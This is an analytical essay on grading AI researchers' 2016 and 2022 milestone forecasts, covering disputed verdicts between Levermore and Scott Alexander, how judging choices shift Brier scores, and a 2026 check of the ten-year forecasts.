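Within two days of publishing his score, Levermore changed two of his verdicts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who was grading the same 32 milestones for a magazine article, *Through a Glass Darkly*, had questioned seven of the verdicts. For two of the seven, he was passing on objections from Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts. Levermore withdrew his claim that AI had beaten the best StarCraft 2 players and accepted that AI could explain moves in a game. The number of milestones met stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

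All of that increase came from game explanation. If the verdict on a milestone with a forecast of *p* changes from unmet to met, the average penalty over 32 milestones changes by

$$\frac{1-2p}{32}$$

Changing the verdict on one milestone changes the average Brier score by 0.025 if the forecast was 10%, and by zero if it was 50%. Levermore rounded the StarCraft forecast to 50%, so the verdict on that milestone could not affect the score. The forecast for game explanation was 10%, and counting that milestone as met raised the total penalty from 6.00 to 6.80.

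### Which humans the machine has to match

The StarCraft milestone requires a system to beat "the best human players" at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar had reached the top 0.15% of players on the European server, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*, but it did not beat the very best. Levermore thought the phrase could mean professionals in general, whom AlphaStar had beaten more often than not, or the few strongest players in the world. He chose the second reading, which seems more natural.

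Another reader defended the original verdict, arguing that DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute because a program that wins by clicking faster than any human is dull to watch, and that a version without the limit might well beat anyone. The survey doesn't mention a speed limit, but it does say that the system gets a video of the screen. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes AlphaStar as using video input, while this reader said it did not work from screen pixels.

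The standard for the transcription milestone is "a typical human" listening to a variety of accents in a noisy place. Alexander had planned to count the milestone as unmet because he misremembered the standard as the best human transcribers. He withdrew his objection after Levermore pointed out the wording and cited Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition system that came close to professional transcribers in OpenAI's own tests. But a third reader who tried Whisper on a noisy, accented recording thought it did worse than a typical person would. This was only one recording, but it was closer to the milestone's conditions than a test on clear speech.

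Translation was harder to settle. The survey requires the system to match a bilingual person with no particular skill as a translator, on most kinds of writing and in most of the popular languages. Alexander counted the milestone as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore counted it as unmet, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could translate web pages better than AI. He also noted that *Le Monde* had journalists edit the machine-assisted translations for its English edition. This editing is weak evidence, since a national newspaper needs better translations than an unskilled bilingual person would produce. Neither side had tested more than a few languages.

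A judge can also change the standard by paraphrasing it. Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Alexander's table lists this milestone as folding laundry as well as "the best humans". Nobody in the exchange claimed that a robot had met even the easier standard, so the paraphrase didn't affect the verdict in 2023, but it could change a later one.

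### What the system may be given

The Python milestone requires a system to write short, readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. The system is "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, could write such code, but it was trained on a huge collection of public programs that included quicksort. Stein-Perlman thought this disqualified Codex.

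Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it is asked to do the task, and that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". He compared this to a StarCraft program that is "given" a video of the screen but can still have been trained on other material.

The survey's other milestones count somewhat against him. The description of recognising an object seen once explicitly allows the system to train on labelled images of other objects, and the description of playing an unfamiliar game allows training on other games. The survey's designers therefore seem to have thought that extra training needed explicit permission, which the Python milestone doesn't give. Even the permission they gave elsewhere covered only other objects and other games, while Codex's training data included the answer.

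The sorting milestone has a similar condition. A system must learn to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore's evidence was an algorithm that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard sorting routine. Stein-Perlman felt strongly that language models should not count here, but deferred to Levermore because this algorithm was not a language model. However, a speed comparison doesn't show that a system learned to sort without being told how. Levermore also said that nobody had tried to find flaws in his argument.

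The verdict on game explanation, the one that moved the score, rests on equally informal evidence. Alexander had played part of a chess game with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well until it began to make impossible ones. Levermore played Scrabble with it and was impressed. He then asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. ChatGPT, which had not seen any play, invented a clear account of what the program was doing and why.

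A strict judge would reject an invented explanation, because the milestone requires an explanation of "the machine's choice of moves". A lenient judge could point out that the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman", which an invented explanation might. Levermore described himself as "just about convinced".

*Forecasting AI Progress* counts the milestone of beating professional testers at all Atari games as met in March 2020, when Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore counts it as unmet, a disagreement that didn't come up in the exchange. The benchmark covers 57 games, so a strict reader could say that it falls short of "all". The paper found only two of its milestones from 2016 met by January 2022, Atari and poker. It had also asked about the Python milestone and image grouping, both of which Alexander dates to 2021. The two sets of judges therefore agreed on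 poker and disagreed on three other milestones for the same period.

### Feasible or published

Levermore counted a milestone as met only if someone had publicly shown a system doing it, which is stricter than the survey's test of feasibility.

The choice of judge can matter a lot, as it did for the milestone of writing a history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore reasoned that if ChatGPT could write one, someone would already have handed one in and boasted about it. One teacher had marked two of ChatGPT's essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. A reader countered that the best paper a philosophy professor received that term had turned out to be ChatGPT's work, but Levermore suspected that the student had written part of it. He then asked ChatGPT for 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who teaches history gave the essay 5 out of 9,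 perhaps 6, which is a strong pass but not a high grade.

Alexander later found better essays written by the new AI model in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Levermore agreed that they were good enough but kept the verdict at unmet because the model had come out after his deadline, though he conceded that OpenAI had obviously built it earlier. Under the survey's definition, that concession should have changed the verdict to met, because if a lab had already built the system by February 2023, the milestone was feasible by then and probably some months before.

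Levermore calculates that counting the essay milestone as met would raise the respondents' Brier score to 0.24. The base-rate forecast would score 0.226 with eleven milestones met, so this one judgment would move the respondents from slightly ahead of the base rate to clearly behind it. But that result depends on rounding. The respondents' dates imply a 38% chance that the essay milestone would be met by the cut-off, which Levermore rounded down to 10%. With interpolated probabilities, the same change raises the score only from 0.216 to 0.224, which keeps the respondents just ahead of the base rate.

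Angry Birds poses the opposite problem, because nobody has shown a system that can meet the milestone and perhaps no leading lab has tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that academic labs, which usually have less computing power, have won the game's AI competition in most years, so the milestone may have been feasible all along. The competition's organisers suspect otherwise, because they think deep learning is poorly suited to the game. Levermore thought lack of effort was the main reason nobody had met the milestone.

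Angry Birds may have been feasible by the cut-off but not achieved because large labs were working on other things. If so, the respondents' 80% forecast, which looks like the survey's worst mistake, was a good one. Levermore's score would not change, since he rounded that forecast to 50%, but the interpolated score would improve from 0.216 to 0.198.

### Do the disputes cancel out?

The table shows how the score would change if a judge reversed each disputed verdict.

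| Milestone | Levermore's verdict | Change if reversed, rounded | Change if reversed, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain moves in a game | Met | −0.025 | −0.023 |
| Transcribe speech | Met | −0.025 | −0.023 |
| Write simple Python code | Met | −0.025 | −0.016 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | Met | 0 | +0.003 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Unmet | +0.025 | +0.009 |
| Write a good high-school essay | Unmet | +0.025 | +0.008 |
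| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Unmet | +0.025 | +0.023 |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | Unmet | 0 | −0.003 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | Unmet | 0 | −0.019 |

A judge who is strict about one milestone is likely to be strict about the others, so disputes like these may not cancel out. They could cancel in the rounded column, where three reversals would lower the score by 0.025 each and three would raise it by the same amount, but only if judges made mistakes in both directions.

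Strict judging lowers the number of milestones met. That helps the respondents wherever their forecast was below 50% and hurts them wherever it was above. Three-quarters of the forecasts were below 50%, so the effects don't balance. Here are the scores if a judge resolves all nine disputes strictly, or all nine leniently:

| | Strict | Levermore | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | 6 | 10 | 15 |
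| Brier score, rounded | 0.138 | 0.213 | 0.288 |
| Brier score, interpolated | 0.158 | 0.216 | 0.234 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.152 | 0.215 | 0.249 |

The counts of 6 and 15 are close to the ends of Levermore's 90% interval, 7 to 15. Much of the improvement under strict judging is unrelated to skill, because rarer events are easier to score well on and the base-rate forecast improves too. With rounded probabilities, the respondents beat the base rate under strict judging and lose to it under lenient judging, while interpolated probabilities reverse both results. Reasonable choices of judge and method can therefore support either the claim that the respondents did better than the base rate or the claim that they did worse.

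One reader argued that Levermore had made the forecasts look better than they were by counting only published results, and Levermore agreed. This is true with his rounding, since any extra success either raises (worsens) the score or leaves it unchanged. Levermore guessed that, if labs had tried, there was a 40–50% chance they would have managed two out of Angry Birds, laundry, the Atari games after 20 minutes' play, and Go with a human's amount of practice. If all four were feasible, the rounded score would rise by 0.025, entirely because of Go, but the interpolated score would fall by 0.006, because respondents had given the other three milestones at least a 50% chance.

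Levermore also replied that his revision hardly affected his conclusion, because the scores for the shifted dates had worsened by a similar amount. The unrevised copy of his post supports this only for sooner dates, whose scores rose by about as much as the respondents' score. The scores for later dates barely changed, because later dates put StarCraft at 10% as well, so the two changed verdicts cancelled out. When recalculated from his table, the respondents' lead over dates 20% later fell from 0.045 to 0.020. Comparing forecasts on the same verdicts removes some of the judge's influence, but only where the forecasts give similar probabilities to the disputed milestones.

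### Scoring a doubtful outcome

One remedy is to use several judges, as Alexander did with three for his article. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The gain is smaller if they influence each other. In the 2023 exchange, Stein-Perlman deferred to Levermore on sorting, and Alexander accepted all of Levermore's verdicts, with some doubt remaining about translation. Judges should therefore write down their verdicts before they talk, with the survey's exact wording in front of them. Using several judges multiplies the work, and a majority vote still reduces a two-to-one split to "met" or "unmet".

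A scorer can preserve that doubt by asking judges for the probability *w* that the milestone was met, then taking the expected penalty:

$$w(1-p)^2+(1-w)p^2$$

Suppose the judges give the essay milestone a 60% chance of having been met. The penalty for a 10% forecast is then 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.49. The respondents' rounded score is 0.228, compared with 0.213 if the judges were sure the milestone was unmet and 0.238 if they were sure it was met. The judges' doubt adds the same amount to every forecaster's penalty, so it doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters. The score is still proper if the judges' probabilities are well calibrated.

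The same method works for all the disputes together. Six of the nine disputed milestones had rounded forecasts of 10%, and the other three cannot affect the rounded score. The expected score is therefore

$$0.1375+0.025\times(\text{expected number of the six that were met})$$

If each of the six milestones is as likely as not to have been met, the expected number met is three and the score is 0.2125, the same as Levermore's. If the verdicts are independent, the number met has a standard deviation of 1.2, which gives the score a standard deviation of 0.031. That is more than half of the 0.054 standard error that comes from having only 32 milestones, and about thirteen times the respondents' lead over the base rate. The drawback of this method is that it makes the judges forecasters too, and nobody can check their calibration. If they give 50% whenever a case is hard to judge, the score will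 favour forecasters who do the same.

Ordinary mistakes by judges have a similar effect, even if each judge is certain. Weather scientists face this problem when their instruments are unreliable. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) separates the true outcome from the recorded one, and cites work by Ferro showing that recording errors can make scores misleading. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that such errors generally favour more spread-out forecasts, which for a yes-or-no event means forecasts closer to 50%. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, a forecaster who believes a milestone has a 10% chance of being met gets the best expected score by forecasting 18%.

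If the error rate *e* is known and is the same in both directions, a scorer can correct for it. Let *S* be the penalty under the recorded verdict and *S*′ the penalty under the opposite one. The corrected penalty is

$$\frac{(1-e)S-eS'}{1-2e}$$

On average, the corrected penalty equals the one a perfect judge would have given. With an error rate of one in ten, the correction reduces the respondents' rounded score from 0.213 to 0.172, because mistaken verdicts add a lot to the score when most forecasts are low and most milestones are unmet. But it assumes that all 32 verdicts are equally doubtful. Nobody in early 2023 was likely to decide by mistake that a machine could routinely prove publishable theorems, so 0.172 is probably too generous to the respondents. The error rate is also a guess. The correction further assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, but Levermore expected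 his to be mostly milestones that had been met without his noticing.

The most transparent option is to publish the score under every defensible set of verdicts. For the nine disputes, the rounded score ranges from 0.138 to 0.288. This method requires no probabilities or error rates, and readers can find the result for whichever verdicts they accept. However, the range shows its unlikely ends as prominently as its middle, and someone still has to decide which verdicts are defensible.

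None of these methods fixes an ambiguous question. Levermore suggested asking about what has happened instead of what is feasible, and the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* had already done so. Respondents forecast when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", wording chosen to make judging easier. The survey also had tighter descriptions of some milestones. The Angry Birds milestone now required winning a named contest against human players. A song had to reach the top forty, whereas in 2016 it only had to be good enough to reach it. An explanation of a game had to help a novice play better, which a scorer could test.

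A drawback of this wording is that respondents must also forecast what labs will choose to do. The 50% date for Angry Birds was mid-2020 in the 2016 survey and late 2022 in the 2019 one. Respondents in 2019 may have thought the task harder or doubted that anyone would bother. New wording also makes rounds harder to compare, which is a reason for the main survey to have kept its 32 descriptions almost unchanged.

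Even when a milestone has a clear criterion, meeting it may not mean much. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* warns that a machine's first success at something can be a fluke or the result of a loophole. Its example is a book by Racter, a simple program whose work interested people only because a computer had written it. An AI-written novel could reach the best-seller list for the same reason, and every judge would have to count the milestone as met.

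## Grading the 2016 and 2022 surveys by predicted date

Alexander graded the survey without a scoring rule. For each of the 32 milestones, he compared the median 50% date from the fixed-probabilities question with the year in which he thought AI had first managed the task. In June 2023 he reported that six of the 2016 milestones had come early and six late, and called the researchers' view of the overall pace "just right". He then graded the 2022 survey, which had asked the same questions, and found nine milestones early and none late. In his article, he tries to explain why the two surveys' results differed so much.

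### Recounting the 2016 result

His table of dates gives these groups:

| Position in June 2023 | Milestones |
|---|---|
| Met four or five years before the median date | 6 |
| Met in the year of the median date (poker, history essay) | 2 |
| Met up to a year after it (image grouping, sorting, simple factual questions) | 3 |
| Unmet, with a median date before 2023 | 5 |
| Unmet, with a median date in 2023 (translation) | 1 |
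| Unmet, with a later median date | 15 |

The number of early milestones is clear, but the number of late ones could be from five to nine. One way to get six is to count the three near misses as on time and translation as late, although translation's median date had only just arrived.

The near misses also depend on which year counts as a milestone's arrival. Alexander used the year someone showed a working system, without Levermore's one-year allowance for feasibility. Moving all eleven arrivals a year earlier gives nine early milestones, two on time and five overdue, so the results no longer look balanced.

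All six early milestones had a median date of 2026 and could not have counted as late in 2023, so the fairer test again uses only the nine milestones with median dates before 2023. Judged by the demonstration dates, only poker arrived on time. With the one-year allowance, four did, which is about as close to half as possible, so the 2016 medians pass this test only with the allowance.

Alexander adds that the researchers' errors were small, because only one milestone, Angry Birds, fell outside their "90% confidence interval". That interval runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, so it contains 80% of the probability. By mid-2023 the 10% dates of 28 milestones and the 90% dates of three had passed, so a calibrated forecaster would expect about three early misses and 0.3 late ones. There was one miss, or two if the new-angle video milestone arrived just before its 10% date, which is slightly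 fewer than calibration implies. The intervals were wide enough, but the central dates were not especially close, since the six early milestones arrived four or five years ahead of ten-year forecasts.

The history essay impressed him most, because the survey predicted it for 2023 and he dates it to 2023. The raw answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* make this look more like luck. The survey's date comes from 20 people, a quarter of whom said four years or less and a quarter ten years or more. Another 22 people answered the fixed-years form, and their median answers were a 25% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, which puts their prediction at 2036. Combining both groups by the survey's published method gives about 2026.

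### Milestones that AI had already met

The 2022 result also needs a recount. Alexander's table for the 2022 survey marks two milestones as unmet, transcribing speech and showing a filmed scene from a new angle, but his table for the 2016 survey lists them as met in 2022 and 2021. The article doesn't explain the difference. Counting both as met raises the number of milestones met early from nine to eleven, which makes the 2022 respondents' forecasts look worse.

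The count of zero late milestones is uninformative because no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds.

The early milestones mix failures of two kinds. AI had already met some of them when the survey ran:

| Milestone | Year met | Median date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | 2025 |
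| Write simple Python code | 2021 | 2025 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2027 |

These answers test whether researchers knew about published results. The poker milestone is the clearest case, since all of Alexander's judges agreed that Pluribus had met it. The median respondent expected it within three years when surveyed in 2016, and within five years when surveyed in 2022, three years after it had happened.

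This result is bad but perhaps not surprising, because the survey assigned milestones at random, and someone who worked on medical imaging might have had to answer about poker. The median would be zero only if at least half of respondents knew that the milestone had been met and were willing to say so. The result is weak evidence of how well the same people would forecast an event that had not happened.

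Some respondents may also have misread the question. Asking how many years remain until a task is feasible suggests that it isn't feasible yet, and Alexander considers whether respondents who saw a solved problem on the list doubted their own understanding. The form allowed zero as an answer, and a few respondents gave it in 2022. At least one gave it for poker in 2016, even for the 90% date.

Outdated milestone descriptions may have misled respondents, but they can't explain much of the result, because among the milestones that came early, only sorting has an outdated background note. The 2023 wording, which Grace and colleagues reproduce, had barely changed since 2016 and still contained notes from about 2015, such as a remark that deep networks "currently" often need hundreds of examples to learn a category. A respondent could reasonably take such a note as a sign that the problem was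 still open.

Respondents may also have treated the milestone questions as questions about adoption rather than feasibility. Grace and colleagues suggest this confusion as one reason for the very late dates people give for automating all occupations. For milestones, respondents might have been forecasting when banks or publishers would use a system, in which case five more years would be a sensible answer for a task that a lab had already managed.

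### The ChatGPT milestones

Alexander uses ChatGPT as a control for the trick-question problem. OpenAI released it a few months after the survey closed, and he credits it with meeting five milestones that nobody had met when respondents answered. He lists their predictions for these milestones as 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. Since these are about the same as their predictions for other hard problems, he concludes that trick questions were not the main cause.

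The list of five milestones for ChatGPT seems to include one by mistake. Its numbers match the five milestones that Levermore's table dates to 2022, and one of those is learning to sort long lists. Levermore's evidence for that one was a specialised sorting algorithm, not a language model. That leaves four for ChatGPT: answering simple factual questions, answering open-ended ones, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining moves in a game.

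The control is also imperfect, because the four milestones were already feasible by the survey's definition when people answered. If OpenAI could release such a system within months, a leading lab could build one within a year. The correct answer was therefore zero, as it was for poker. But the evidence for poker was public, while respondents had to infer what ChatGPT could do from earlier language models. The four milestones therefore test whether researchers could judge the state of the art from outside the leading labs. That is closer to foresight than remembering Pluribus, but it is not a forecast of distant progress.

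According to Alexander, eight of the nine early milestones arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. This was almost inevitable for milestones that were already feasible or only months away, because respondents answered in years and even a 10% date one year away would have been too late. The count shows that respondents were surprised, but it doesn't distinguish a 10% date one year away from one five years away.

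A better test leaves out the four milestones that AI had clearly met before the survey. If respondents had given each of the other 28 a 10% chance of arriving within a year, they would have expected about three to arrive, but seven did. Those seven are transcription, sorting, the essay and the four that ChatGPT met. If the milestones were independent, seven or more would arrive about one time in 55. But four of them arrived together in ChatGPT, so the result is closer to one big surprise than to seven separate ones.

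The two surveys' predicted dates were also closer together than the contrast between "just right" and nine early milestones suggests. The median date for answering open-ended factual questions was 2026 in the first survey and 2027 in the second. For the Python milestone, it was 2026 in the first and 2025 in the second, so the later survey was slightly closer to the actual date. If ChatGPT had appeared in 2026, both surveys would have looked accurate on open-ended questions. A four-year error is tolerable in a ten-year forecast but a serious miss when the event is only months away.

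### Predicting the order

Alexander reports a "truly abysmal" correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that the 2022 respondents expected soonest and those that AI managed. His table supports this, with a correlation of 0.18 between the median dates and whether each milestone had been met. Milestones that had been met tended to have earlier dates.

He doesn't give the same figure for 2016, but for the same nine milestones, the 2016 dates have a correlation of 0.26, which is not much better. Correlations like these are sensitive to a few very distant dates, so it helps to pair a milestone that was met with one that was not and check which had the earlier median date, counting ties as half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

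| Milestones counted as met | 2016 dates right | 2022 dates right |
|---|---|---|
| The nine in the 2022 table | 69% | 67% |
| All eleven | 63% | 67% |

The 2022 respondents were about as good at ordering the milestones as the 2016 respondents. Neither group did well, partly because so many milestones had the same predicted date. Fifteen of the 32 had a median forecast of ten years in 2016, and sixteen had a median forecast of five years in 2022. The 2022 respondents did worse on timing, which is what any explanation of the difference between the surveys has to account for.

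### A distance that sounds reasonable

Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, whatever year they are asked, rather than really estimating a date. He compares this to Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Suppose respondents translate "hard, but people are making progress" into six years. They will say 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the event happens in 2023, the 2016 respondents will look prescient and the 2022 respondents foolish, although both used the same rule.

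As evidence, he calculates how far each median date moved between the surveys. If respondents always predicted the same number of years ahead, every date would be six years later in the 2022 survey. He argues that if they believed in fixed dates and learned nothing new, no date would have moved. The median shift was three years, halfway between these two cases.

That median hides large differences:

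| Median date given in 2016 | Milestones | Median shift by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 9 | 5.5 years later |
| 2023 or 2024 | 4 | 3.5 years later |
| 2026 | 15 | 1 year later |
| 2036 or later | 4 | 19 years earlier |

Only the first row fits a constant distance. For the fifteen milestones due in 2026, respondents mostly kept the date, so the distance shrank from ten years to about five. For the most distant milestones, they cut the distance sharply. By 2022, they placed nearly every milestone two to ten years away. The longest 2022 median in Alexander's own table is 15 years, for proving publishable theorems, which contradicts his claim that hard-sounding tasks were about 50 years away in both surveys.

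Some of that convergence may be noise. The 2016 median of 35 years for the Putnam mathematics competition came from 18 people, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 11 to 65 years. With samples this small, extreme medians tend to be followed by less extreme ones even if nobody's opinion has changed.

The assumption that a consistent forecaster's date would stay still is also wrong. If a milestone hasn't arrived after six years, that is information, and it should move the date later. The forecaster can rule out the part of her original curve that has already passed, and her new median is the time *t*, counted from the first survey, at which

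$$F(t)=\frac{1+F(6)}{2}$$

Suppose her first answers were 10% at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20. With straight lines between those points, she gave the milestone an 18% chance of arriving within six years. If six years pass without it and she learns nothing else, her new median is where the old curve reaches 59%, halfway between 18% and 100%. That is 12.25 years after the first survey, so her date should move from 2026 to 2028. If her 90% date had been 15 years, it should move by about one year.

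The respondents' median shift for the milestones due in 2026 was also one year, so their answers there look like those of a consistent forecaster who had seen little to change her mind. In the extreme case, where a milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a consistent forecaster would put it the same number of years away every time she was asked. A constant distance can therefore reflect ignorance about timing rather than carelessness.

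The habit that Alexander describes is easier to see in the milestones that were overdue or just falling due. By the same calculation, the dates for laundry, telephone banking and the Atari games after 20 minutes' play should have moved by 2.5 to 3.6 years, but they moved by 5 to 6. The date for StarCraft 2 should have moved by 3.6 years and moved by 4. (Alexander's table shows 5 because it puts the 2016 median at 2020 instead of 2021.) For poker and the other milestones already met, no consistent reasoning could justify a later date if respondents knew about the results.

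### The same people three years later

Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so comparing the two surveys mostly means comparing different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* offers a more direct test. Its authors contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. 84 replied, and they could match milestone forecasts for 41 of them.

Across the 18 milestones that these people forecast twice, the median 50% date moved 2.7 years later in the 3.35 years between surveys, which is close to the constant distance that Alexander suspected. New respondents in 2019 did not show this pattern. With the same method of combining answers, their typical date was about three and a half years earlier than in 2016. With the original survey's method, it was about four months later.

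The results from the returning respondents are very uncertain because the largest group, for translation, had ten people, and one milestone had a single respondent. Their combined milestone forecasts did not differ significantly between the two years, although a separate test on the fixed-probabilities answers showed later dates in 2019 (*p* = 0.04). The 2019 survey's stricter wording should also have pushed dates later. These results weakly support the constant-distance explanation, but they are the only evidence from the same people in both years.

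As with ChatGPT, respondents to the 2019 survey didn't see that a result was imminent. They put the 50% date for beating professional testers at all Atari games at 2024, but according to the paper, Agent57 met the milestone only five or six months after the survey. Their forecast was still much closer than that of the 2016 respondents, which was late 2033 by the same method.

The paper grades both surveys by comparing the number of milestones met by January 2022 with the number expected from the forecast curves:

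| Survey | Expected | 95% range | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.92 | 1 to 7 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1.65 | 0 to 4 | 1 |

Both surveys pass, but almost any forecast would. The 2016 survey would have failed only if no milestones had been met, or if at least eight had. Still, this grading stopped before ChatGPT was released. Under its stricter verdicts, progress was, if anything, slightly slower than the researchers expected.

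### The shift after ChatGPT

The 2023 round is a stronger test of whether respondents keep predicting dates the same number of years ahead, because each milestone received about 250 answers. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts moved earlier than in 2022 for 21 of the 32 milestones and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so if respondents had predicted the same number of years ahead, every date would have moved more than a year later. On average, the predicted dates were therefore over two years closer to the survey date than in 2022.

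This shift is probably too large to be noise. The paper gives a standard deviation of 2.0 years across milestones and a standard error of 0.18, but with 32 milestones the standard error should be about 0.35. Even with the larger standard error, the average shift is nearly three standard errors from zero, and further from what a constant distance predicts. The added venues don't seem to explain the shift, since respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest where the two groups were compared.

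So researchers do revise their dates when something dramatic happens. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds, and the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in the second. This fits a weaker version of Alexander's explanation, in which respondents default to a familiar number of years until prominent news makes it implausible.

It also means that a survey's apparent accuracy depends on when it runs. The 2022 survey closed less than four months before ChatGPT came out, which was very bad timing for a questionnaire with so many language tasks. Timing helped the 2016 survey. It ran early enough that a ten-year guess about language looked only a little slow, and Alexander graded it before most of the milestones in games, robots and music that it placed ten years away could count as late.

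## The ten-year forecasts that came due in 2026

Respondents filled in the 2016 questionnaire between 3 May and 28 June, so their answers about the "next 10 years" came due between the same dates in 2026. A scorer can now use the fixed-years group's ten-year probabilities without adjusting them.

Nobody appears to have scored the ten-year forecasts yet. In 2023 Levermore expected there to be about twice as much data after another five years. According to a note on one copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, an update would probably come within a year, but none seems to have been published. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks only recent forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders and himself. The scores below are therefore new calculations from the medians that AI Impacts published, each based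 on forecasts from about 20 people.

### Which milestones AI has met

A task that was feasible in 2023 is still feasible, so Levermore's ten successes still count, apart from any that he was wrong to accept. The history essay also counts, because he and Alexander both accepted essays that came just after his deadline. The other 21 are harder to score, because no complete set of verdicts seems to have appeared since 2023, and a verdict of "unmet" from early 2023 is poor evidence about mid-2026.

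The evidence of change is clearest in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that checks its author's own predictions for the year, reports that several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. This doesn't quite meet the survey's Putnam milestone, because the Olympiad is for school pupils and the Putnam is for undergraduates. But Todd reports that AI scored 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. A leading lab with such systems could very likely match the best Putnam entrants within a year. The table below therefore lists the Putnam milestone as met, based on this inference rather than on a Putnam result.

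The theorem-proving milestone is a closer call. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that passed formal proof checkers. Todd puts the number at hundreds by October, a figure that goes back to OpenAI's own claims. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each, though nobody has formally validated the result. (In December 2024, by his account, the median respondent to the fourth round of the survey expected AI to do something like that in about 2054.)

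When Planned Obsolescence said that AI could now get a paper into a top mathematics journal, several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. That is a fair objection to the prediction, but it doesn't apply to the survey's milestone, which requires only theorems that such journals would publish. The milestone is stricter in another way, because the system must prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" and must also come up with them, whereas someone else has already posed an open problem. A judge could reasonably decide that the milestone has or hasn't been met.

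The new evidence on games doesn't match the milestones well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. A later model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the author thinks is not far from what a ten-year-old would need. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents with software designed for that game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. These results don't settle whether AI can play a random game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of playing it, which is the survey's milestone.

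Even less evidence is available for songs. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in October 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that, by 2028, AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. But respondents to these surveys have previously given future dates for milestones that had already been met, so this is very weak evidence that the song milestone was unmet even in October 2023.

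In the table, "disputed" means that judges disagree about the milestone or its wording leaves real doubt. "Open" means that Levermore judged the milestone unmet in February 2023 and no later evidence settles it. No milestone is marked as definitely unmet, because that would require a current check against the survey's wording. For the laundry milestone, for example, someone would have to time a robot against an ordinary shop employee. Where the fixed-probabilities group gave no date at exactly ten years, the figure is a linear interpolation between its dates, or 90% if its 90% date falls before the ten-year mark.

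| Milestone | Fixed-years answer | Fixed-probabilities answer | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | 90% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Transcribe speech | 65% | 50% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 50% | 90% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 50% | 90% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
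| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | 50% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | 50% | Met | Verdict of February 2023 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 25% | 65% | Met | Both judges satisfied, 2023 |
| Match the best at the Putnam competition | 5% | 7% | Met | Inferred from Olympiad, July 2026 |
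| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 70% | 90% | Disputed | Judges' exchange, 2023 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | 90% | Disputed | Judges' exchange, 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | 65% | Disputed | Judges' exchange, 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | 50% | Disputed | Agent57, March 2020 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | 50% | Disputed | Judges' exchange, 2023 |
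| Explain moves in a game | 30% | 50% | Disputed | Judges' exchange, 2023 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 5% | 10% | Disputed | Open problems, August to October 2026 |
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 90% | 90% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Imitate a particular singer's songs | 60% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 57.5% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
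| Fold laundry | 55% | 90% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | 50% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking | 40% | 90% | Open | Unmet in February 2023 |
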